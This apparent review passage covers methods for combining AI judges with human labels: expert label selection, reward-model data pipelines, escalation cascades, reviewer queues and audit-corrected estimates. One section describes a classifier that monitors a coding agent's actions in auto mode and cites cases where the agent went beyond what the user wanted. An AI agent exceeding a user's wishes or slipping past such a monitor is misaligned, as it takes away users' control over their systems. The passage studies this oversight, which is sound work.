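Real experts labelled ads for a Google Ads project to detect advertisements that break its policies, such as clickbait. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a language model labelling a large set of ads. Software then groups similar ads, handling those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two, so the method picks out pairs of similar ads with different labels for the experts to judge. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover a wider range of ads, so that they don't all show the same confusion. The method splits the experts' labels at random between training the model and testing it, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

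Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one answer is very common. If two labellers each call 95% of ads benign, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only 0.47.

They compared models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels with models trained on roughly 250 to 450 expert labels, on an easier task and a harder one. Switching to expert labels raised a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task, and stayed at 0.13 on the harder one. These tests used about 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The 10,000-fold figure in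 the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the article gives no detailed results.

The experiment changed several things at once. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts' kappa with one another was 0.81 and 0.78. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads broke the policy, compared with about 40% of the selected ones. Without a few hundred expert labels on random ads for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from choosing the ads and how much from hiring better labellers. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably, which their experts barely exceeded on the easier task and just missed on the harder one.

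Selection is still easy to defend here because violations are rare. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain four or five examples at most. An expert would spend nearly all their time confirming that the other ads are not clickbait.

### Using known errors to find others

All these methods use a model's own uncertainty or contradictions to choose what people check. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI, instead starts from mistakes that people have already confirmed. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and had people verify fewer than 500,000 of them. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, together verifying 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at 10 to 70 cents a pair. At that pace, they would have verified about 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total.

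The pipeline first uses these verified pairs to test the current reward model. Whenever the model gets one wrong, the pipeline retrieves the eight most similar pairs from the unverified pool. If the model gets it right with probability p, the pipeline retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which means four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 90%. AI judges then label the retrieved pairs, and their prompts include similar human-labeled pairs as examples, so one human label can help find a weakness in the reward model and also guide the AI judges in correcting it.

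In a test of the first round, filtering the data with AI judges and no human guidance raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no gain. But 290,000 filtered pairs, most of them labelled by AI judges, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

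Liu and colleagues prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy for human labeling, rather than the most uncertain pairs. They discarded any pair that an annotator couldn't decide. Many ambiguous pairs were useless, such as two replies to a vague question that both asked for clarification in slightly different words. As a result of this policy, the reward model learns less about questions on which people reasonably differ, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

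### Buying reasons as well as verdicts

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, however well a developer chooses the pair of responses. A person who has read both responses carefully knows much more, including why one is better. *EnGRICH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tries to use those reasons.

A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Training usually rewards it whenever it chooses correctly. With only two possible answers, a model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time, and training will then reinforce the bad reasoning.

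Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000, or 20%, came with critiques written by people. A language model turned each critique into a list of key points, and a second model learned to produce such lists for new pairs. A third checks the reward model's critique against the list. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three matches, one omission and one error scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only if it picks the right response, so a fluent argument for the wrong response earns nothing.

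With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.2 across seven benchmarks, up from 65.9 when trained on the verdicts alone. A 12-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3, up from 67.4. Most of the benefit came from applying the human criteria to the 48,000 pairs without critiques. When Li and colleagues used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs that had them, the larger model averaged 67.4, no better than with verdicts alone. The critiques thus worked rather like the written principles of *Constitutional AI*, except that the criteria came from people's comments on particular responses.

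Li and colleagues took the critiques from an existing public dataset, HelpSteer3, so they did not buy them for this purpose or choose which pairs would get them. They also kept the number of pairs fixed, not the budget. A critique takes longer to write than a verdict, so a developer would need to know whether 12,000 critiques are worth more than the additional verdicts the same money would buy. The benefit did grow as the number of critiques rose from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

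### When uncertain pairs teach less than random ones

Two experiments from 2026 challenge the idea that uncertain pairs teach the most. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared ways of choosing two of the answers for an AI judge to label. They then used the labels to train reward models and to train policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model.

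Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked poorly for training policies, raising the average benchmark score by 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. For reward models, the two approaches performed about equally well. The best active methods chose pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. They raised the policy's score by 12.0 and 12.7 points, and did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues think a clear difference in quality gives a cleaner signal, whereas uncertain pairs often consist of two similar answers.

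This result complicates the case for using human labels this way, because a cheap AI judge can usually tell when one answer is obviously better. One method in the comparison used no judge. It paired an answer from a very small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and assumed that the larger model's was better. Policies trained this way gained 13.7 points, the most of any method. For reward models, the method worked less well than random pairs, with a gain of 10.0 points compared with 27.8. The most useful pairs for training a policy directly may therefore be those that least need a person, while a reward model, which has to recognise subtler differences, gains more from real judgments on varied pairs.

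*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over random selection even for a mixed strategy, which chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. When GPT-5 mini labelled responses for harmlessness, random selection gave a higher win rate for all three models tested, by 3 to 19 points. The mixed strategy did help in some fragile cases. One small model lost almost 10 points of general ability on average when trained on random pairs against one of the weaker reward models, but lost none when trained on pairs chosen by the strategy.

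Oh and colleagues also object that selection made each training cycle 20 times slower, taking 181 seconds instead of 9. This objection is serious when labels come from a cheap AI judge, but much less so when they come from people. If the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, less than a third of the 67 cents that Lee and colleagues estimated for a single human label. Selection would therefore pay for itself if it saved even one human label per cycle.

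Both experiments used AI labels, and Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The experiments show that selection can fail even without human error. Human error would probably make uncertainty sampling perform worse, because the model stays uncertain about pairs that people label inconsistently, so the method keeps selecting them for more labels.

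### Errors that selection never reaches

Selection can also miss a mistake because the model is confident in the wrong label. Suppose an AI judge consistently prefers longer answers. In RLTHF, the reward model learns this preference from thousands of labels and also scores the longer answer higher. The pairs that the judge got wrong for this reason then have large positive gaps, so they are at the top of the curve, among the labels accepted without human review, and the next reward model is trained on them again.

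As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from this trusted region, less than 0.1% of the data. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs. A judge that got the whole task wrong would stand out in such a sample. But an error affecting one trusted pair in a thousand would have only a 15% chance of appearing even once, and a single disagreement would look like an ordinary slip.

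The other methods have similar gaps. The members of an ensemble built on one large model can share that model's mistakes, and when they all agree on a wrong answer, it isn't sent for a human label. In the Google Ads method, if the model labels every example of a new kind of clickbait as benign, no nearby ad has a different label, so the experts never see any of them. Skywork's pipeline starts from errors that people have confirmed, so it can find a confident mistake only if the human-verified set already contains something similar.

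Human labels on randomly chosen items will include some of the AI judge's confident errors. If the judge is confidently wrong about a type of pair that makes up 2% of the data, 1,000 random labels will include about 20 of those pairs, while 10,000 labels on the pairs it is least sure about may include none. Random labels also let us estimate how often the judge is wrong overall, which we can't do directly from selected labels because they come mostly from hard cases.

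## The case for escalating uncertain verdicts to stronger judges and people

Supporters of escalation would pay for a better judge only where a cheap AI judge is unsure. A platform deciding whether to remove a post, or a developer whose agent is about to delete a folder, needs the right verdict on that particular item. This differs from active learning, where the labelled items hardly matter once the model has learned from them.

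### When a verdict is worth a person's time

Suppose an AI judge is right about an item with probability p, and a person would be right about it with probability q. A wrong verdict costs L, and the person's judgment costs h. Keeping the AI verdict has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating costs h, plus (1 − q)L for the chance that the person is also wrong. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

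(q − p)L > h

The left side is the expected gain in accuracy times the cost of an error, so the developer should escalate when p is below q − h/L. If people are right 95% of the time and charge $1 per judgment, and an error costs $20, the threshold is 0.95 − 1/20, or 90%. Rules of this kind go back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should decline to decide.

Let a be the AI price and e the escalation rate, the share of items that go to a person. Then

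cost per item = a + e × h

error rate = (1 − e) × (error rate on kept items) + e × (error rate on escalated items)

In this invented example, an AI verdict costs 1 cent, a person's costs $1, and an error costs $10. The developer sorts the items by the AI judge's confidence.

| Confidence | Share of items | AI judge right | Person right | Value of escalating an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 98% | 97% | −$0.10 |
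| Medium | 20% | 85% | 90% | $0.50 |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 85% | $2.50 |

Only the low-confidence items are worth the $1 cost of escalation. Escalating these items, which make up 10% of the total, brings the average cost to $0.01 + 0.1 × $1, or $0.11 per item. The error rate is 4.9% on the items that aren't escalated and 15% on those that are, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 15%, or 5.9%.

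| Policy | Judging cost per item | Error rate | Total cost, with errors at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | $0.01 | 8.4% | $0.85 |
| Escalate low confidence | $0.11 | 5.9% | $0.70 |
| Escalate low and medium | $0.31 | 4.9% | $0.80 |
| People judge everything | $1.00 | 5.6% | $1.56 |

If an error cost $50, escalating a medium-confidence item would be worth $2.50, and the developer should escalate those items too. The high-confidence items should stay with the AI judge however much an error costs, because people do slightly worse on them in this example. For the same reason, people judging every item would make more errors than a system that escalates 30% of them.

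The escalation rule compares two judges on the same item, but the AI judge's confidence describes only one of them. An AI judge may be 70% confident about each of two items, while a person would be right 95% of the time on items like the first and 65% of the time on items like the second. Only the first is worth escalating. Researchers in learning to defer, a field that grew from work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, therefore include the expert's past decisions in training so that the system can learn where the expert does better. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes methods that train the model and the deferral rule together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) mentions other methods that keep the model fixed and learn only when to defer, which suit a developer who rents an AI judge and can't retrain it. Both kinds need a record of human verdicts on similar items, and a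 developer without one has to rely on the AI judge's confidence.

### Setting a threshold that carries a guarantee

Many developers can't estimate what an error would cost but can name an error rate they would accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) gives them a way to turn that rate into a confidence threshold.

The researchers first checked whether judges' confidence could be trusted and found it far too high. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs, and its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 22 points. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gap was 37 points.

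Their remedy, called simulated annotators, is to ask the judge the same question several times, each time showing it a few past choices by a different person. The judge predicts what that person would choose, and the average of the predictions is its confidence. If five runs give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the verdict is A with a confidence of 70%. The method reduced GPT-4 Turbo's gap to about 10 points and Mistral-7B's to about 8. But much of the improvement may have little to do with imitating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in GPT-4 Turbo's examples with random ones, the gap still fell from 22 points to 11.

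The next step is to choose the threshold, using a calibration set of human-labelled items, usually 500 of them:

1. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk of missing that target.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, the procedure counts the calibration items above it and the judge's disagreements with people on them.
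3. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate that would produce so few disagreements with probability δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, the procedure tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 100 items and δ is 10%, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 17%. The threshold passes if α is 20% and fails if it is 15%. If the judge and people agree on all n items, the bound R solves (1 − R)ⁿ = δ, so with the same δ, 22 items are enough to show a rate below 10%.

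The procedure guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the judge agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the items it decides. The guarantee can fail only if the procedure passes the first threshold whose true disagreement rate is above α. That happens only if the calibration set contains unusually few disagreements, which has a probability of at most δ. Because the procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, the developer can try hundreds of them without increasing that risk.

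The method extends to a cascade, in which the cheapest judge goes first and each later judge receives only the items the earlier ones left undecided. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the items that reach it and split δ equally among the judges. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the total risk of missing the target is still at most δ.

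On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the pairs. A cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met a target of 80% agreement while deciding 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions. With a target of 85%, the cascade decided 63.2% of the pairs. It met that target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% guaranteed by setting δ = 10%. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen only because it appeared to meet the target on the calibration set met it in 54% of the splits.

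At the 85% target, a cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as having GPT-4 judge every pair once. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost 0.66 times that GPT-4 baseline and still decided 60.9% of the pairs.

The guarantee covers only the items that the cascade decides, and at an 80% target it allows one in five of those verdicts to be wrong. A person still has to judge the fifth of items that the cascade leaves undecided. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per pair and found that, on average, 90% of people chose the majority answer on pairs the cascade decided, compared with 82% on pairs it left undecided. The cascade was therefore leaving harder cases to people, but a single person's verdict is also less dependable on those cases, so q falls along with p in the escalation rule.

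### When new items differ from the calibration data

The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same population as the calibration set. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of the items above its confidence threshold. Then a new kind of item arrives on which its confidence is just as high, but it agrees with people only 60% of the time. Once the new kind makes up 30% of the items the judge decides, overall agreement is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60%, or 77.5%, which is below the guaranteed 80%. Because the judge's confidence hasn't changed, the developer won't detect the drop without new human labels.

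Jung and colleagues tried a mild version of this by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. All the questions came from the same website, so the test gives little evidence of how the cascade would handle a change of subject.

A change in difficulty caused a larger problem in a later experiment. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold, aiming to lose no more than two points of accuracy relative to sending every pair to the stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two-thirds of the pairs came from RewardBench, a fairly easy benchmark, and the rest from JudgeBench, which has harder reasoning, mathematics and coding problems. On new pairs, the cascade gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost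 4.8 on JudgeBench. A developer who saw only the combined accuracy could have missed the JudgeBench loss.

### Stronger AI judges before people

The first judge in that experiment was JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. A thousand verdicts cost about 4 cents from JEV and $12.18 from GPT-6 Astra. The cascade kept JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and escalated the rest to GPT-6 Astra, which decided 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs. The cascade was right on 93.4% of all the pairs, slightly more than the 92.5% GPT-6 Astra got right alone, because JEV was right about some pairs that GPT-6 Astra got wrong.

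The cost was 41% of GPT-6 Astra's usual fee, higher than the 32% that the simple cost formula predicts. Judging the escalated pairs with GPT-6 Astra must therefore have cost almost 30% more than average. Human reviewers may well need longer for hard cases too, so a price h based on typical items would understate the cost of escalation if they do.

Li and colleagues recommend using about 100 labelled items to set a separate threshold for each kind of work, so that even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy stays within two points. They tested this live on two new sets of difficult problems, where JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but saved only a quarter of the fee. When the first judge is weak, careful calibration protects accuracy but gives up most of the savings. Escalation also can't fix mistakes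 that both judges make. GPT-6 Astra made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench.

Escalation did worse in Lail and Markham (2026), *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, which used RewardBench 2, where a judge has to find the best of four answers. A small model scored each answer eight times, and the more its scores varied, the more often a larger model scored the answer too. The larger model alone, scoring each answer once, was right 71.7% of the time. Escalation was right 74.9% of the time at 1.6 times that cost, but averaging the small model's eight scores was right 79.2% of the time at 1.2 times that cost. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised that accuracy to 81.5% at almost no extra cost.

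One reason is that variation in the scores was a poor sign of error. If we pick one right and one wrong verdict at random, the scores behind the wrong one vary more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a sample of 100 prompts from the same benchmark, JEV's confidence was lower on the wrong verdict about 82% of the time, and a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy while escalating 20 of the prompts. The escalation threshold was chosen after the results were known, so the cascade's result shows what is possible more than what a developer could expect.

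Lail and Markham turned off reasoning in all their models and tested this form of escalation on only about 340 examples. Still, their result suggests that developers could compare a stronger judge with the average of several answers from the cheap one before paying for the stronger judge, though averaging won't remove judge bias.

### Escalation in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main subscription plans. In auto mode, an AI judge replaces most of these approval requests.

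Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets an agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can check and undo those edits later. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

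The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would allow the action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the classifier reasons through the case and decides again. Because the design escalates only "block" verdicts, and all of them regardless of confidence, reasoning can correct false alarms but can't catch a danger that the quick check allowed.

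In Anthropic's tests, reasoning cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The 6.6% and 17% figures come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent may also ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. A harmless session would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions at a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

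Anthropic keeps people out of most decisions because it doubts that they review carefully. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. In the escalation rule, q may be lower than p for routine requests, so escalating them would gain nothing even if people's time were free. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

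### A fixed number of reviewers

The escalation rule assumes that a person is available whenever the gain justifies the price, but a large platform has far more items than its reviewers can handle. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. If each reviewer could check 10,000 posts a month, an invented figure, together they would cover 0.25% of posts. The platform would then have to set the threshold so that it escalated only the 0.25% most worth reviewing, even if many more posts were worth the price of a review.

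In practice the reviewers can't even use all of that capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats escalations as a queue. With one reviewer who completes μ cases an hour, λ cases arriving an hour, and random arrival and review times, the average wait before a review starts is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours

Suppose the reviewer can complete 20 cases an hour. The average wait is 3 minutes when 10 cases arrive an hour, 27 minutes when 18 arrive, and 57 minutes when 19 arrive. When 20 arrive an hour, the queue grows without limit. A slightly more cautious threshold that adds one case an hour can therefore double the wait.

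While an escalated case waits for review, a harmful post stays visible or an agent sits idle. Some decisions also have a deadline, since a review is useless once nobody can reverse the action. SARC requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer can get to it in time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When escalations exceed it, the operator should slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

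A fixed confidence threshold copes badly with changing demand. At busy times it sends reviewers more cases than they can handle, and at quiet times it leaves them idle while the AI judge makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post for review only if the expected loss that a review would prevent exceeds the cost of delaying other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. If d is the cost of that delay, the escalation rule becomes

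(q − p)L > h + d

As the queue grows, d rises and fewer items qualify. In simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

Reviewers may make a similar adjustment without being told to. The mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that reviewers will let riskier AI drafts through unchecked as work piles up. An organisation's staff could then review less and less while its official threshold stays the same.

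Escalation shares a weakness with active learning. If the model wrongly treats a type of post as harmless, people may never label a post of that type. Lykouris and Weng therefore let the system add a post to the human review queue because its label would be informative, but they allow only one such post to wait at a time so that these posts don't crowd out urgent ones.

### Reliability, review and cost together

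A buyer choosing between two AI systems needs to know how much human review each would require, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a test that reports reliability, the amount of human review and the operating cost together. For a given confidence threshold, they calculate

reliability = coverage × accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy

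cost per case = cost of running the AI system + (1 − coverage) × cost of a review

They applied it to 750 audits of hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the cheapest threshold for each system that exceeded a reliability target by at least five percentage points, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system needed a lower confidence bound of at least 76%, since an estimate just above the target could be due to chance.

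Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 qualified with people reviewing 29.6% of its cases, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At a hypothetical $50 per review, that averages $14.80 per case for Sonnet 5 and $19.60 for GPT-5.4, before the cost of running the models. People reviewed only 10.9% of GLM-5.2's cases, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, too low to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which left so few possible thresholds that it qualified only when people reviewed every case.

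No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of them right, and calculated how low that accuracy could fall before each system stopped qualifying. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The 90% assumption may be generous, since AI systems escalate the cases that are hard for them, and Jung and colleagues found that people also disagree more on such cases. If clinicians were right on only 85% of the escalated cases, GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer qualify, but the other two would.

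## The case for random human audits that correct AI labels

Under escalation, people never see the verdicts that an AI judge is confident about, so its confident mistakes stay in the results. A random audit gives every item a chance of human review. Most audited items already have the right AI label, so the audit corrects few individual verdicts. Its purpose is to measure how far off the AI judge is on average, so that the developer can subtract that error from an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that are acceptable.

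Collecting more AI labels can't replace human audits. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five AI judges with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems where people had a clear preference. It counted how many verdicts each judge needed to pick the same winner as people in at least 95% of random resamples. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Google's Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. But Sonnet missed the 95% threshold on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, because their verdicts favored the system people liked less or were split too evenly. A developer with only the AI verdicts could not have known which of the five judges to trust.

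### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 answers and passes 74% of them. People then label a random 500 of them. On those 500, the AI judge passed 75% and people passed 70%, so the judge was 5 points too lenient. Subtracting 5 points from 74% gives an estimate that people would pass 69% of all 10,000 answers.

This is prediction-powered inference, which estimates a quantity from many AI labels and corrects the estimate with a small random sample of human labels. Survey statisticians have used the same kind of correction since the 1970s. With N AI labels in all, and human labels on n of the same items,

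estimate = average AI label on all N items + average of (human label − AI label) on the n audited items

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the judge's bias raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. But the second term is noisy, since it comes from only n items. If the judge is poor enough, the gaps between human and AI labels vary more than the human labels do, and the developer would have done better to ignore the AI judge. The usual remedy is to multiply the AI labels in both terms by a weight λ:

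estimate = λ × average AI label on all N items + average of (human label − λ × AI label) on the n audited items

At λ = 0 this is just the average human label, and at λ = 1 it is the simple correction. The best weight is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels, both of which the developer can estimate from the audited items. With that weight,

variance = σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

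Here σ² is the variance of a human label, and ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. The AI labels predict a share ρ² of the variance in human labels. The estimate averages this predictable part over all N items and the rest over only the n audited items.

For yes-or-no labels, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one if half of the answers deserve a yes and the judge errs equally often in both directions. So 85% agreement gives a correlation of 0.7, and 95% gives 0.9. The AI judge in *GDPval* had 66% agreement, which by the same rough arithmetic gives only 0.32. Even unlimited free labels from such a judge would replace only about a tenth of the human labels.

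When one label is much more common than the others, chance agreement is high, as it was with the advertisements. If 95% of answers are acceptable and a judge passes 95% of answers at random, its pass rate is right, but its labels have zero correlation with people's, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed. The developer can't just trust the pass rate, because only human labels could show that it is correct.

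Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of discarding human labels after using them to check that an AI judge agrees with humans well enough. Kim would keep these labels in the final estimate, and uses an equivalent variance formula to plan how many to buy. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human labels, and a pilot finds that ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI labels, 65 human labels are enough. More AI labels would help little, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human labels.

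The plan depends on the pilot measuring ρ² accurately. If ρ² is really 0.5, those 65 human labels and 2,000 AI labels give the precision of about 126 human labels, not 200. The estimate is still right on average, but its margin of error is wider than planned.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets out practical conditions for small evaluations. The developer should adjust the judge's prompt on items outside the audit sample. Otherwise the judge may do better on the audited items than on the rest, and the measured error will be too small. If the evaluation compares several models on the same questions, people need to label every model's answer to each audited question.

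### How many labels of each kind to buy

Let c_h be the price of a human label and c_a the price of an AI label, so that the total cost is n × c_h + N × c_a. Doubling both n and N halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the product of variance and cost depends only on the ratio n/N. Writing r for that ratio,

variance × cost = σ²[(1 − ρ²)c_h + ρ²c_a + (1 − ρ²)c_a/r + ρ²c_h × r]

Only the last two terms contain r. The first of them falls as r rises and the second grows, and because their product is fixed, their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives

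n/N = √((1 − ρ²)c_a / (ρ²c_h))

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a rule of this form. At the best ratio, the variance as a share of what the same budget would give if spent on human labels alone is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_a/c_h))²

The table applies this to a budget of $1,000, with human labels at $1 and AI labels at one cent.

| | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
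|---|---|---|
| AI labels per human label | about 10 | about 21 |
| Human labels bought | 911 | 829 |
| AI labels bought | about 8,900 | about 17,100 |
| Variance, relative to human labels alone | 61% | 28% |
| The same if AI labels were free | 51% | 19% |

Most of the money still goes to people, 91% in the first case and 83% in the second, and the split is the same at every budget. Without an audit, a bigger budget requires a less biased judge. The audit removes the bias, so all the remaining error shrinks as the budget grows.

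Cheaper AI labels bring little further benefit. With ρ = 0.7, even free labels would lower the variance only from 61% to 51%. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would lower it to 46% at the original price of one cent, and would be worth choosing at up to about five cents a label. A judge whose correlation is below about 0.2 isn't worth one cent a label, because spending the money on human labels would give more precision.

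### A twofold limit for the newest models

Developers most want to evaluate their newest model, which may be better than any AI judge they have. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that in this case AI labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI labels the developer collects.

Suppose the model answers a share b of questions correctly. The judge marks each answer right or wrong, and its marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The proof can be put as a question about guessing whether an answer is right:

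1. Always guessing "right" fails at a rate of 1 − b. Following the judge fails at least as often, and so does guessing the opposite of each mark. Knowing the judge's mark therefore doesn't make the best guess any better than 1 − b.
2. Among answers that get a particular mark, let a share s be right. The best guess there fails at a rate of s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller. The variance that remains is s(1 − s), which is the smaller of the two multiplied by the larger. Since the larger is at least one half, the remaining variance is at least half the failure rate.
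3. Averaged over both marks, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Before anyone saw the marks, the variance was b(1 − b). The share that remains is 1 − ρ², so 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2b).
4. Since b can't exceed 1, 1 − ρ² is at least one half, and ρ² is at most one half.

With unlimited AI labels, the variance is σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, so n human labels give at most the precision that 2b × n human labels would give alone, where b is the model's accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time, the gain is at most a factor of 1.6. The gain approaches a factor of two only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, and this assumes AI labels are free. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an AI label, even a judge with ρ² = 0.5 gives only the precision of spending 1.65 times the budget on human labels alone.

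Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method that uses only the human and AI scores has a lower variance than the weighted estimate, so a cleverer correction wouldn't avoid the limit. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't help much either, because a similar twofold limit applies.

Their experiments mostly found smaller gains than the theory allows. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The gain stayed below twofold except when strong models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot responses, the gain was below twofold for all six chatbots. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below twofold even when the strongest model judged the weakest. These models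 are old now, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it also applies when newer judges evaluate newer models.

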